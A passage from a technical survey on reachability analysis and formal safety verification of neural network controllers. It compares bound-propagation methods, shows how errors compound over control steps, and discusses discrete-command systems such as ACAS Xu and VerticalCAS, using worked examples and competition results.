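CROWN works backward from the output. To find an upper bound on a command, it writes the command as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. It replaces each neuron that has a positive weight by its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative weight by its lower line. The result is a weighted sum of that layer's inputs, which are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so the procedure can repeat until only the state variables remain. In the two-neuron controller, the second neuron has weight $+1$ and the first has weight $-1$, which gives

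$$u\le\frac{r-x}{2}-\alpha x.$$

The tool combines the coefficients of $x$ before it substitutes any numbers, so terms that cancel in the real network can also cancel in the bound. The tool needs limits on every neuron's input to draw the lines, and running the same procedure on each neuron as if it were the output gives the tightest limits. According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

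Every slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a tool can optimise the slopes for the quantity being bounded and stop at any time without losing soundness. The "α" in α-CROWN refers to these optimised slopes. For the two-neuron loop, when both neurons share one slope, the bound on the size of $x+u$ is $r\,(1/2+|1/2-\alpha|)$, which the optimiser minimises at $\alpha=1/2$.

Zonotope methods work forward through the network, keeping the symbols that describe the state and adding a new one for each neuron that bends. In the example, both lines have slope $1/2$, so the zonotope gives $u=-x\pm r/2$, the same as the optimised CROWN bound. In deeper networks, forward methods choose each neuron's lines before they know how later layers will use its output. Shen and Chou (2026) give this as the reason forward propagation of linear bounds is often looser than CROWN in *Parallel Differentiable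 Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*.

Polynomial methods replace the lines with curves. A Taylor polynomial cannot follow the bend of a ReLU, but a Bernstein polynomial can approximate it, because it is built from the function's values at evenly spaced points. With the three points $-r$, 0 and $r$ it is

$$\frac{(z+r)^2}{4r},$$

which is never below the ReLU and never more than $r/4$ above it. When the tool subtracts the polynomial for the second neuron from the one for the first, the squared terms cancel and leave $u=-x\pm r/4$. The error is half that of the lines. POLAR-Express bounds a network neuron by neuron in this general way.

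ReachNN fits one polynomial to the whole network instead, so errors from individual neurons do not accumulate. For the two-neuron controller, the fit is the line $-x$, which is exact, but the tool still has to prove that the error is small. It can do this by checking a grid of states and bounding how fast the network can change between them. The product of the norms of the two layers' weights gives a bound of 2 per unit of $x$, although the true rate is 1. With 101 evenly spaced states, the proven error bound is $0.03r$. The number of checks does not depend on how many neurons the network has, but a grid this fine over 12 inputs would need about $10^{24}$ states.

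Exact star-set methods avoid relaxation for ReLU networks. A star set is a centre plus a weighted sum of vectors, with linear constraints on the weights. When a neuron's input can have either sign, the method splits the star in two and computes each half exactly. Each piece keeps the exact relation between the network's inputs and outputs, but every such neuron can double the number of pieces. The tool NNV offers this method and, for larger networks, a version that relaxes the neurons instead of splitting the stars.

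The table applies these methods to the two-neuron loop, where the true next state is 0.

| Method | Bound on the command | Largest next state | What remains of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | between $-r$ and $r$ | $2r$ | nothing |
| CROWN, lower slope 0 | $-x/2\pm r/2$ | $r$ | half of the linear part |
| CROWN, optimised slope | $-x\pm r/2$ | $r/2$ | all of the linear part |
| Zonotope | $-x\pm r/2$ | $r/2$ | all of the linear part |
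| Quadratic Bernstein fit to each neuron | $-x\pm r/4$ | $r/4$ | linear and curved parts |
| Polynomial fit to the whole network, 101 states | $-x\pm0.03r$ | $0.03r$ | linear and curved parts |
| Exact star sets | $-x$ on each of two pieces | 0 | everything |

The competition offers some evidence that the link between commands and states matters for real controllers. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, α,β-CROWN passed only an interval of commands to the plant tool Flow\*, and the pair decided 2 of 29 cases. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds with Flow\*'s Taylor models symbolically, which keeps the commands tied to the states. Sasaki and colleagues report that it decided 21 of the 22 instances it ran in 2026. The link accounts for only part of the improvement, because the two sets of cases differ and CROWN-Reach also splits the initial set, into 1,024 pieces for the quadrotor.

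On TORA, the cart with the rotating weight, JuliaReach had to split the initial set into 240 boxes for the ReLU controller and took 66 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the splitting to approximation error. For the sigmoid and tanh controllers, JuliaReach needed no splitting and took about 0.1 seconds each. This does not show that ReLU is harder in general, because the ReLU task covers 20 seconds of the system's motion instead of 5 and starts from a set several times as wide.

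### Training a controller that is easier to bound

Two networks can steer a plant equally safely and still differ greatly in how loose their bounds are. The navigation benchmark in the 2026 competition tests this. A robot with position $(x,y)$, heading $\theta$ and speed $v$ obeys

$$\dot x=v\cos\theta,\qquad \dot y=v\sin\theta,\qquad \dot\theta=u_1,\qquad \dot v=u_2,$$

where the network sets $u_1$ and $u_2$ between −1 and 1 every 0.2 seconds. The robot starts at rest with $x$ and $y$ between 2.9 and 3.1. It must stay out of a square obstacle where both coordinates lie between 1 and 2, and after 6 seconds both must be between −0.5 and 0.5.

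The benchmark has two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and a tanh output. One learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, improving by trial and error in simulation. The other learned from sets of states instead of single states.

| Tool | Standard controller | Set-trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | proved in 412 s, with recursive splitting | proved in 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | proved in 135 s, with 640 pieces | proved in 22 s, with 25 pieces |
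| JuliaReach | not proved | proved in 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result | proved in 33 s, with 225 pieces |

CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the standard controller meets the specification, so JuliaReach's failure came from loose enclosures. Sasaki and colleagues do not report whether JuliaReach's enclosure touched the obstacle or was too wide for the goal. As in the other benchmarks, immrax analysed a controller that reacts continuously.

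*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and reports the same pattern on slightly smaller navigation networks. JuliaReach again verified only the set-trained network, as did NNV, which took 32 minutes.

Set-based training places a small box of radius $\epsilon$ around each training state and encloses the box in a zonotope. It passes the zonotope through the network with the same kind of relaxation that a verifier uses, which yields a zonotope of commands with centre $c$. The training then raises the quantity

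$$Q(s,c)-\frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\sum_i\ln d_i.$$

$Q$ is a second network's estimate of the long-term reward for issuing command $c$ in state $s$, $d_i$ is the width of the command set in its $i$-th coordinate, and $\eta$ sets the weight of the width penalty. The first term rewards good control and the second penalises wide command sets. In a variant, training also penalises the spread of $Q$ over the command set.

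The width comes from both the network's real sensitivity to the state and the looseness of the relaxation, and the penalty reduces both. A shorter verification time therefore does not show how much of the speedup came from a tighter relaxation and how much from a controller that reacts less to the state. Retraining also changes the system, so a proof about the retrained controller does not show whether flags on the old one were false.

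Training against attacks is a weaker remedy. It searches for individual input changes that cause bad behaviour and trains the network to withstand them. Wendl and colleagues compared three such methods with ordinary training, and none improved the worst-case reward that CORA could guarantee. The set-trained controllers remained verifiable under input errors up to nine times as large.

Koller and colleagues found an even sharper contrast in networks that recognise handwritten digits, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1. A standard attack failed to fool the attack-trained network on 98.4 percent of test images, but a single zonotope pass verified none of them. For the set-trained network, the attack failed on 97.5 percent and the zonotope pass verified 95.9 percent. The output enclosures were about 150 times as large for the attack-trained network as for the set-trained one. A failed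 attack doesn't prove robustness, but the zonotope's failures on the attack-trained network were probably mostly false alarms.

Robust training lowers performance somewhat. The digit recognisers lost little accuracy, scoring 98.8 percent on unaltered images against 99.4 percent for the attack-trained network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy fell from 83.0 to 63.9 percent. Wendl and colleagues report a milder loss for controllers. On a quadrotor that moves only up and down, the version that penalises only the command set flew more slowly and reached its goal later. When input errors are small or absent, such controllers can do worse than ordinary ones. Training also took longer on the navigation task, where ten epochs (rounds of training) took 4.35 seconds instead of 2.35, and 12.4 seconds with the additional penalty on $Q$.

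## Errors fed back through the loop over many steps

A tool that overestimates the width of the reachable set by a factor of 2 at one control step will often still prove that step safe. However, the next step starts from the enlarged set, so the overestimate compounds at every step. Over the 50 steps of the cruise control benchmark, a factor of 2 per step would multiply the width by about $10^{15}$.

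### A stable loop that appears unstable

Connect the two-neuron controller from the previous section, which always returns $u=-x$, to the plant

$$x'=1.5x+u,$$

where $x'$ is the state after one control step. With no command, this plant moves the state 50 percent further from zero at every step. The controller more than compensates, so the closed loop is $x'=0.5x$ and halves the state each time. Let the state start in $[-0.1,0.1]$ and let the unsafe set be $|x|\ge1$. No trajectory ever gets further from zero than where it started, so any flag is false.

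If the current enclosure is $[-r,r]$, each bound on the command gives a different half-width for the next one:

| Bound on the command | Next state | Growth per step | Half-width after 3 steps | After 6 steps | First flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | $1.5x\pm r$ | 2.5 | 1.56 | 24.4 | step 3 |
| Lines, lower slope 0 | $x\pm r/2$ | 1.5 | 0.34 | 1.14 | step 6 |
| Lines, lower slope 1/2 | $0.5x\pm r/2$ | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | never |
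| Exact | $0.5x$ | 0.5 | 0.0125 | 0.0016 | never |

The interval bound ignores how the command depends on the state. At $x=r$ the real controller issues $-r$, which brings the state back to $0.5r$, but the tool also allows the command $+r$, which pushes the state out to $2.5r$. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) describes this approach as treating the controller like an adversary. A stronger controller then makes the analysis worse. With $u=-cx$ and $c$ between 0 and 1.5, each step multiplies the true state by $1.5-c$ but multiplies the computed half-width by $1.5+c$. At $c=1.5$, every state reaches zero in one step, but the computed set triples in width.

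With lower slope 1/2, the enclosure stays the same size at every step. This proves that the state avoids the unsafe set, but not that it settles near zero. If the specification required the state to end within ±0.001, the true loop would meet this requirement in seven steps, but the enclosure would stay at ±0.1.

The choice of slope has a surprisingly large effect here. For a common lower slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the upper bound on the next state is

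$$1.5x+\frac{r-x}{2}-\alpha x=(1-\alpha)x+\frac r2,$$

whose largest value is $(1.5-\alpha)r$. Slope 1 therefore gives $0.5r$, which is exact. A tool that chose the slope to make the range of commands as narrow as possible would pick slope 0 and raise a false alarm at step 6. So a tool should choose its bounds on the network for their effect on the next state.

Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, take a step in this direction for linear plants. They compute each face of the next enclosure separately, using the upper line for a command if a larger command pushes the state towards that face, and the lower line otherwise. They then maximise over all current states, so each state keeps its own range of commands. This was much faster than an earlier method based on semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation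 that takes more computation, but it gave looser sets. When they used some of the saved time to split the initial set, they got a tenth of the earlier method's looseness in half its time.

When the growth factor is constant, starting from a smaller set only delays the flag. Each halving of the initial set delays it by less than one step for the interval tool and by 1.7 steps for the tool with lower slope 0. To prove ten steps safe, the interval tool would need an initial half-width below 0.0001, about a thousandth of the given one.

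### When only a smaller initial set can be verified

The growth factor in this loop doesn't depend on the width because the bend of each ReLU neuron lies in the middle of the interval. If the interval is half as wide, the gap between the lines and the ReLU is also half as wide. Sigmoid and tanh neurons behave differently, because a short piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight. If $M$ is the largest magnitude of the second derivative of the activation function $\phi$, then the tangent at the centre $c$ of the interval satisfies

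$$|\phi(c+d)-\phi(c)-\phi'(c)\,d|\le \frac{M d^2}{2}.$$

Halving the width therefore divides this error bound by four. For tanh, $M$ is about 0.77.

Take a controller with one state variable as input and one hidden layer, where neuron $i$ has input weight $a_i$ and output weight $b_i$. If the state lies in an interval of half-width $r$, the input of neuron $i$ varies by at most $|a_i|r$ around its centre. The errors of all the neurons together change the command by at most $kr^2$, where

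$$k=\frac M2\sum_i|b_i|\,a_i^2.$$

Suppose that the linear part of the loop halves the width, as before, and that the command enters the plant with weight 1. The tool then computes

$$r'=0.5r+kr^2=(0.5+kr)\,r.$$

The growth factor $0.5+kr$ equals 1 at $r=0.5/k$. If $r$ starts below this threshold, the enclosure shrinks and the growth factor falls with each step, until the enclosure shrinks almost as fast as the true set. If $r$ starts above it, the enclosure grows by a larger factor at each step and diverges.

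With $k=1$, the threshold is a half-width of 0.5. A set with half-width 0.45 shrinks to 0.024 in ten steps. One with half-width 0.55 grows slowly at first, to 0.58 and then 0.62, but passes 4 at step 7 and 150,000 at step 10. Larger weights lower the threshold. For 20 tanh neurons with input weights of 1 and output weights of 0.5 or −0.5, $k$ is 3.85 and the threshold is 0.13.

A plant with curved dynamics adds a quadratic error in the same way. The oscillators that Xie and Alanwar tested appear to have such a threshold at a stored box width of about 1.

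The model suggests a reason why some tools can verify a benchmark only from a smaller initial set. Sasaki and colleagues report three such cases in the 2026 competition:

| Benchmark | Tool | Required initial set | Verified initial set | Share of the required volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | JuliaReach | six variables within ±0.4 | within ±0.004 | $10^{-12}$ |
| Spacecraft docking | JuliaReach | two velocities within ±0.28 | within ±0.14 | 1/4 |
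| CartPole | CORA | two variables within ±0.1, two within ±0.05 | within ±0.04 and ±0.02 | 2.6% |

The limit on the quadrotor comes from JuliaReach rather than the system, because CORA proved the specification from the full set in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach proved it in 58 minutes. JuliaReach's settings are also consistent with the model. It cut off its Taylor polynomials after the first-order terms in the state, so every quadratic effect went into the error interval. CORA's polynomial zonotopes can keep quadratic terms.

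This model hasn't been proven to be the cause in these cases, though. JuliaReach also converts between shapes at every control instant, which could explain its failure on the full set. A constant growth factor above 1 would also let a small enough initial set pass if the horizon is short. Recording how long the enclosure lasts from several initial widths could separate these explanations. Under a constant factor, each halving of the initial width would add the same number of steps, while under the threshold model the enclosure would last for any horizon once the width fell below the threshold. Sasaki and colleagues give only one reduced set for each case, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

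A proof for a smaller starting set also leaves the remaining starting states unverified. Splitting the full set into boxes can cover them, but the quadrotor would need about $10^{12}$ boxes of the size JuliaReach verified.

### Bounding several steps at once

Tools usually enclose the reachable set at every step, which is called one-step propagation or, in some papers, concrete propagation. Multi-step propagation, also called symbolic, computes the set several steps ahead, for example ten, directly from the current one. It treats several copies of the closed loop as a single function and encloses only the final output. Everett and colleagues name the accumulation of error over many steps as an open problem and suggest multi-step propagation as a remedy.

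Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *OVERT*, built a tool that combines the two. It analyses plants in discrete time with ReLU controllers, and works as follows:

1. It rewrites the plant's equations as sums of functions of one variable. For example, it turns a product into an exponential of a sum of logarithms, after shifting the variables to make them positive.
2. It bounds each curved function above and below by a chain of straight segments.
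3. It encodes the bounds and the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. These variables record which side of its bend each ReLU is on, so the tool doesn't relax the network.
4. It finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable at the chosen step, which together form a box.

A ten-step query contains ten copies of the loop and keeps the intermediate states as variables. The solver therefore considers only states at step 9 that have a possible history back to the starting set. With one-step propagation, it would consider every state in the box for step 9.

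Multi-step propagation removes the wrapping in the rotating square example. Boxing the square after each of ten 45-degree turns produces a final box 32 times as wide as the original square. A single ten-step query boxes it only once, after a total turn of 450 degrees, when its sides are upright again and the box fits exactly.

It gains nothing in the scalar loop. An interval stores the set of states without loss, so all the growth there comes from relaxing the neurons, and a longer query relaxes the same neurons over the same ranges. With lower slope 1/2, the state after two steps is

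$$x_2=0.5x_1\pm\frac r2=0.25x_0\pm\frac r4\pm\frac r2,$$

whose half-width is $r$, the same as after two separate steps. A tool that tightens its sets by switching to multi-step propagation was therefore losing precision in the enclosures between steps. If the sets stay the same, better bounds on the network or a smaller initial set are more likely to help.

The experiments by Sidrane and colleagues mostly measure the precision lost by using boxes, because their tool encodes the network exactly and bounds the plant's functions to within 2 percent. In one test, a pendulum starts between 1 and 1.2 radians from upright, and its angle must stay above −0.2167 radians for 25 steps. One-step sets were too loose to prove this for either of two controllers. Multi-step queries ending at steps 10, 20 and 25, with one-step sets in between, proved it for both. For the larger controller, this took just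 under 12 minutes, compared with less than 4 minutes for the one-step sets.

The gains were smaller on other systems. On TORA and a simple car model, Sidrane and colleagues limited queries to five steps because longer ones became too large to solve, and the resulting sets were only somewhat tighter. On cruise control over 55 steps, with queries ending at steps 20, 40 and 55, the improvement was modest. They attribute this to the closed loop itself, and one-step sets may not grow much on that benchmark.

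Sidrane and colleagues also compared OVERT with NNV on the smaller pendulum controller, without splitting the initial set. OVERT proved the property in 99 seconds, while NNV failed after 483 seconds. Over the first 20 steps, NNV's sets were up to three or four orders of magnitude wider than OVERT's. After that they collapsed and no longer contained the true states, probably because of numerical errors. The comparison may understate what NNV can do, because it was made for continuous-time plants and Sidrane and colleagues added the discrete-time support.

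Multi-step queries are also somewhat loose because they rely on the one-step sets. To bound the sine in the pendulum's equation at step 8, for example, OVERT needs a range for the angle at that step, which it takes from the one-step set. If the one-step sets have already grown wide, the longer query's bounds on the plant are loose as well.

OVERT can also skip the final box. It adds the unsafe set to the program as a constraint and checks whether any solution exists. If none does, the system is safe at that step. This avoids the precision lost by boxing and was faster in every experiment. For the largest TORA controller, the time fell from more than 18 hours to less than 9 minutes. Any solution found is a trajectory of the approximated system, which the real system may not follow, so the result may still be a false alarm.

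Long queries take a lot of computation because each step adds another copy of the network, and solving time can grow exponentially. Rober and How report that pure multi-step propagation ran out of memory when analyzing a ground robot that had to avoid two obstacles over 52 steps. A fixed alternation like OVERT's finished in under 10 seconds but did not prove the robot safe. It therefore matters when long queries are used, and Sidrane and colleagues chose this by hand.

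*TTT* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2024) presents an algorithm that chooses query lengths automatically. It starts with queries from the initial set, first one step long, then two, then three, until it estimates that a longer query would exceed the time budget. It then covers the rest of the horizon in jumps of the longest length that fit the budget. The queries from the initial set also keep errors low near the start, where even small ones compound over all the later steps.

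Sidrane and Tumova tested the algorithm on the pendulum, TORA and two car controllers. Its sets were about as loose as those from the hand-made schedules, but it took 20 to 70 percent less time. The researchers measured looseness by comparing the total volume of the computed boxes with that of boxes around a million simulated runs. A larger budget usually gave tighter sets, but not always, because a shorter query can give a tighter result than a longer one if it starts from a tighter set.

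A tool that jumps several steps ahead still has to check the steps in between, since the system could be unsafe at one of them. For this reason, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), which covers controllers that act on camera images, computes all the sets from one step ahead to $m$ steps ahead. OVERT uses one-step sets for the steps in between. These are looser, so they can cause a false alarm even if the sets at the ends of the long queries don't overlap the unsafe set.

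Another approach keeps the exact relation between successive states, so no error enters the loop. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, do this for ReLU networks with an internal memory, which feeds back into the network along with the plant's state. They compute sets of pairs, each a state and its successor, and store them as hybrid zonotopes, which are zonotopes with some symbols restricted to two values. This avoids placing several copies of the network in one problem. The amount of computation depends on the number of two-valued symbols, so their method can limit that number. To stay within the limit, it ranks the neurons whose bend lies inside their input interval $[l, u]$ by the area of the triangle between the ReLU and its upper line, $-lu/2$, and relaxes some of them.

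### Frequent control steps and discrete time

CartPole's controller runs every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so the tool must analyze the network 500 times, compared with 50 times for the quadrotor. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent control steps make the analysis looser. The only CartPole proof in the 2026 results is CORA's, which starts from the smaller initial set and took 227 seconds.

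More steps don't necessarily mean more error. A wrong command moves the plant less when it acts for a shorter time, so the error that loose bounds on the network add at each step shrinks roughly in proportion to the control period. Ten short steps then add about as much error as one step ten times as long. But boxing a set or converting its shape can widen it by a similar percentage at every control instant, however short the period. Widening by 1 percent per instant multiplies the width by 1.6 after 50 steps and by 145 after 500.

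CartPole is also demanding because the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must all stay within ±0.001 from 8 seconds onwards, although position and angle can start 100 times as far from zero. An enclosure that merely doesn't grow, like the slope-1/2 enclosure in the scalar loop, would fail this specification.

Some analyses replace the continuous plant with a discrete-time one by Euler's method:

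$$x(k+1)=x(k)+f(x(k))\,\Delta t.$$

The competition defines the discrete-time versions of its benchmarks this way, and OVERT analyses plants of this form. Sidrane and colleagues warn that a discrete-time system and the continuous system it comes from are different problems, and that their results are not directly comparable. An alarm can therefore be correct for the discrete model but false for the original plant.

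For example, TORA's cart would oscillate on its spring forever with the same amplitude if the rotating weight exerted no force. Euler's method with $\Delta t=0.1$ multiplies the amplitude by $\sqrt{1.01}$ at every step. The amplitude grows by only about 8 percent over the 15 steps that Sidrane and colleagues analysed, but it would grow 2.7-fold over the 20 seconds of the competition's version. A cart that starts with position 0.7 and velocity −0.7 would then leave the safe range of ±2 in the model, although the real cart would never move further than 0.99 from its rest point. Even an exact reachability tool would flag the model as unsafe, and simulating the model would seem to confirm this, so only a simulation of the continuous plant would reveal the mistake.

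Tools that keep continuous time avoid this error, but they have to enclose all the states the plant passes through during each stretch of time. In one benchmark, a car must reach a goal region within 10 seconds, and in simulations it arrives only at the last moment. The enclosure of the last stretch therefore also contains states from just before the car arrives. JuliaReach instead evaluates its Taylor model at exactly 10 seconds, which gives a smaller set. This works because the car only has to be in the goal region at one moment. A safety specification applies at every moment, so the tool would have to check the whole enclosure.

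### Safety conditions on several variables

Even a tight enclosure can cause a false alarm if the safety check discards the links between its variables. In cruise control, whether the cars are far enough apart depends on the positions of both cars and the speed of the ego car. If the tool knows only a range for each, it has to combine the rearmost position of the lead car with the foremost position and highest speed of the ego car. Sidrane and colleagues point out that these extremes may not occur together, so the ranges can overlap in a way that suggests danger although the cars are safe. They instead bound the quantity

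$$x_{\text{lead}}-x_{\text{ego}}-1.4\,v_{\text{ego}}$$

directly, which keeps the links and proves the benchmark safe.

Spacecraft docking has a curved safety condition. The position $(s_x,s_y)$ and velocity $(v_x,v_y)$ of the spacecraft, measured relative to the one it approaches, must satisfy

$$\sqrt{v_x^2+v_y^2}\le0.2+0.002054\sqrt{s_x^2+s_y^2},$$

so the speed limit falls as the spacecraft gets closer. Sasaki and colleagues blame this condition for the fact that the benchmark remains unsolved.

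The initial set leaves almost no margin. Both position coordinates start between 70 and 106, and at the nearest corner the speed limit is 0.403. With both velocities at 0.28, the speed is 0.396. If the tool's velocity ranges widen by 2 percent while the positions stay the same, the enclosure touches the unsafe set. JuliaReach's smaller initial set has a top speed of 0.198, which makes the margin about 28 times as large. JuliaReach may have succeeded there more because of this larger margin than because its enclosure grew more slowly.

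A tool that can only test flat boundaries must replace the circle of allowed velocities with a polygon inside it, which can cause more false alarms. A regular octagon inside a circle of radius 0.403 has sides 0.373 from the centre. If one side faces the diagonal, the tool flags the starting velocity (0.28, 0.28) before the spacecraft has moved, although that velocity is allowed. A regular polygon needs at least 17 sides to avoid this false alarm in every orientation.

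CORA's reachable set explodes on the same benchmark. The plant is linear, so the growth most likely comes from the bounds on the controller, which has two layers of 256 tanh neurons, and from feeding the errors in those bounds back through 40 control steps. The curved safety condition can't explain the growth, because the reachable set doesn't depend on it.

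## Controllers that choose among a few commands

The controllers discussed so far compute a number, such as an acceleration, that changes only slightly when the state changes slightly. Other controllers choose from a short list of commands. Their network scores each command, and the controller issues the one with the best score. This divides the state space into regions with different commands, and the command changes abruptly at the boundary between two regions.

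The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Once a second, it gives the drone (the "ownship") one of five commands in response to another aircraft (the "intruder"): no turn, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The original design looks up the command in tables of more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much for older aircraft computers. A newer design replaces the tables with 45 networks that take up about 3 megabytes. The previous command and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs. That network scores each command, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

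### States on both sides of a boundary

Suppose an aircraft is $x$ feet above an intruder, with negative $x$ meaning below. The controller orders a climb if $x\ge0$, which adds 110 feet to $x$ in one control step, and otherwise orders a descent, which subtracts 110 feet. Every trajectory therefore ends the step at least 110 feet above or below the intruder.

A tool whose current enclosure is $[-20,20]$ finds that both commands are possible. As with interval bounds on a network, it has to allow either command from every state in the box. It computes $[90,130]$ for the climb, although the real states lie between 110 and 130. If a separation below 100 feet is unsafe, the tool raises a false alarm, because an aircraft could reach 90 only by climbing from 20 feet below the intruder, where the controller never orders a climb.

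Splitting the box into pieces 5 feet wide clears this alarm. The pieces that touch $x=0$ still allow both commands, but the worst false state is now $-5+110=105$. Splitting reduces the surplus, but some piece will always touch the boundary and allow both commands.

A tool may also keep a command that the controller never issues in the box, because the tool's bounds on the scores are loose. For example, a score of $x$ is always lower than a score of $x+0.1$, but for $x$ in $[0,1]$ their ranges are $[0,1]$ and $[0.1,1.1]$. These overlap, so comparing them cannot rule out the second command. Bounding the difference between the scores would rule it out.

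### Following every command that remains possible

Clavière and colleagues handle the ambiguity by storing each set of states as a pair: a box, and the one command that the plant is carrying out. For each pair, their tool does the following at every control step:

1. It encloses the plant's motion for one second under the paired command, with rigorous bounds on the numerical error. This takes ten substeps, because a single box for the whole second would contain many states that no trajectory visits.
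2. It selects the network that belongs to the paired command.
3. It bounds that network's five scores over the box at the start of the second, and lists the commands that could have the lowest score.
4. It pairs the box at the end of the second with each command on the list.

The controller needs time to compute, so a new command takes effect one step after the measurement. The scores therefore come from the measurement at the start of the second. The tool stops following a pair once its box is entirely outside the ownship's sensor range.

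One pair can produce five new ones at each step, so in the worst case there are almost 10 million pairs after ten steps and about $10^{14}$ after the 20 steps of the analysis. Most boxes lie well inside the region of one command and produce a single successor, so the number grows only where boxes cross boundaries between regions. Clavière and colleagues still cap the number of pairs. When it exceeds the cap, the tool takes the two boxes with the same command whose centres are closest and replaces them with the smallest box that contains both, repeating this until the number is within the cap.

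They set the cap at five boxes, the lowest possible value because boxes with different commands cannot merge. If all five commands remain possible, each command keeps exactly one box, however far apart the boxes merged into it were.

Merging boxes adds states that no trajectory visits. Suppose the intruder is about 6,000 feet ahead after one second of turning. A strong left turn makes it appear 3 degrees further to the right, and a strong right turn makes it appear 3 degrees further to the left. The two boxes are more than 600 feet apart, and the intruder's relative heading differs by 6 degrees between them. The merged box covers the gap and also combines the position from one turn with the heading from the other. In a more extreme case, the intruder is to the left of the ownship in one box and to the right in the other. The smallest box around both can contain the ownship's position, in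 which case the tool reports a collision that neither box contained.

### The starting states that remained unproved

Clavière and colleagues analysed encounters in which both aircraft fly at the same altitude and the intruder flies straight. The ownship flies at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600. The intruder starts somewhere on a circle of radius 8,000 feet around the ownship, heading inwards, and a collision means coming within 500 feet. A single box around all the starting positions would include the centre of the circle, where the aircraft would already have collided, so they had to split the set from the beginning. They divided the circle into 629 arcs and the headings into 316 ranges, which makes 198,764 boxes. When the tool could not prove a box safe, it split the box into eight and tried again, up to twice.

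The analysis took about 12 days and proved 90.3 percent of the starting states safe. The hardest cases were intruders approaching from ahead and to the left or right. For these, the tool proved only about 75 percent of the states safe, compared with 85 to 100 percent elsewhere, and took about 50 times as long.

The other 9.7 percent could contain real collisions, false alarms or both. Clavière and colleagues did not simulate these states and leave the search for unsafe trajectories to future work. For some of the states, the enclosure may never have touched the collision set. The tool counts a box as proved only if the enclosure avoids the collision set and the intruder leaves sensor range within 20 seconds, so longer encounters always remain unproved. The published results do not separate these two reasons for failure. The researchers suggest using the map of unproved states to decide when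 a drone should switch to a more robust controller, which is useful whether or not the alarms are real.

### Covering the state space with a grid

Another way to avoid exponential branching is to fix the boxes in advance. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) divides the whole state space into cells and uses a network verifier to list the commands the network could give in each. Starting from the cells that cover the initial set, the tool computes the region each cell could reach in one step under each of its possible commands, and marks every cell that the region touches. It then repeats this from the marked cells. The grid limits the number of marked cells, but the tool rounds the reachable set outwards to whole cells at every step.

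One example is a car in a valley whose engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it must rock back and forth to gain speed. The network chooses between pushing left, pushing right and not pushing. Across 341,523 cells, the verifier ReluVal found 344,127 possible commands in total, so fewer than 1 percent of the cells had more than one possible command. Testing 100 random states per cell missed one command, which would have made the analysis unsound. The verifier Reluplex listed three extra commands, which the network issues only just outside the cells concerned.

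Julian and Kochenderfer wanted to prove that the car always reaches the top. The proof fails if a cell can reach itself, because the analysis then cannot rule out that the car stays there forever. They therefore split such cells until none could reach itself. They proved that the car reaches the top even if a disturbance changes the engine's push by up to 0.25, where full push is 1. In 10,000 simulations with the disturbance always opposing the engine, the car reached the top for every disturbance below 0.5. Julian and Kochenderfer attribute part of the gap to over-approximation and expect smaller cells to narrow it.

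Their second example is VerticalCAS, an open-source system loosely based on an early prototype of the collision avoidance system for airliners. It issues one of nine climb or descent instructions each second. A near collision means that the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically and 500 feet horizontally. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), the same researchers analysed a version with 653,600 cells for each previous instruction, using smaller cells near the intruder's altitude. They also kept part of the link between altitude and climb rate. If $h$ is the intruder's relative altitude, $v$ the ownship's climb rate and $a$ its acceleration, then for a level intruder

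$$h'=h-v-\tfrac12a,\qquad v'=v+a,$$

so $2h'+v'=2h-v$, whatever the acceleration. Bounding this sum as well as $h'$ and $v'$ excludes combinations that no acceleration produces.

Julian and Kochenderfer then allowed the pilot's acceleration to vary from its expected value by increasing amounts. With no variation, the marked cells stayed at least 390 feet from the intruder when the aircraft lost horizontal separation. With a variation of 5 feet per second squared, they stayed 101 feet away, just enough for a proof. With 6 feet per second squared, they came within 12 feet, and the analysis flagged the system as possibly unsafe. Julian and Kochenderfer note that over-approximation could be the cause.

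### Two errors inside each cell

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Sydney Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to measure how much a grid exaggerates danger. Its method treats the aircraft's acceleration as random, with known probabilities, and computes an upper bound on the probability of a near collision from each cell. The pilot in the model follows the previous instruction instead of the current one, and accelerates in the wrong direction 20 percent of the time. A yes-or-no analysis would probably flag such a system, and could well be right to, because a long enough run of wrong accelerations may cause a near collision. The upper bound shows how likely a near collision is at most.

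A cell that overlaps the unsafe set has a risk of 1. For every other cell $c$, the bound is

$$P(c)=\max_{a\in A_c}\;\sum_i p_i\,\max_{c'\in C_i(a)}P(c').$$

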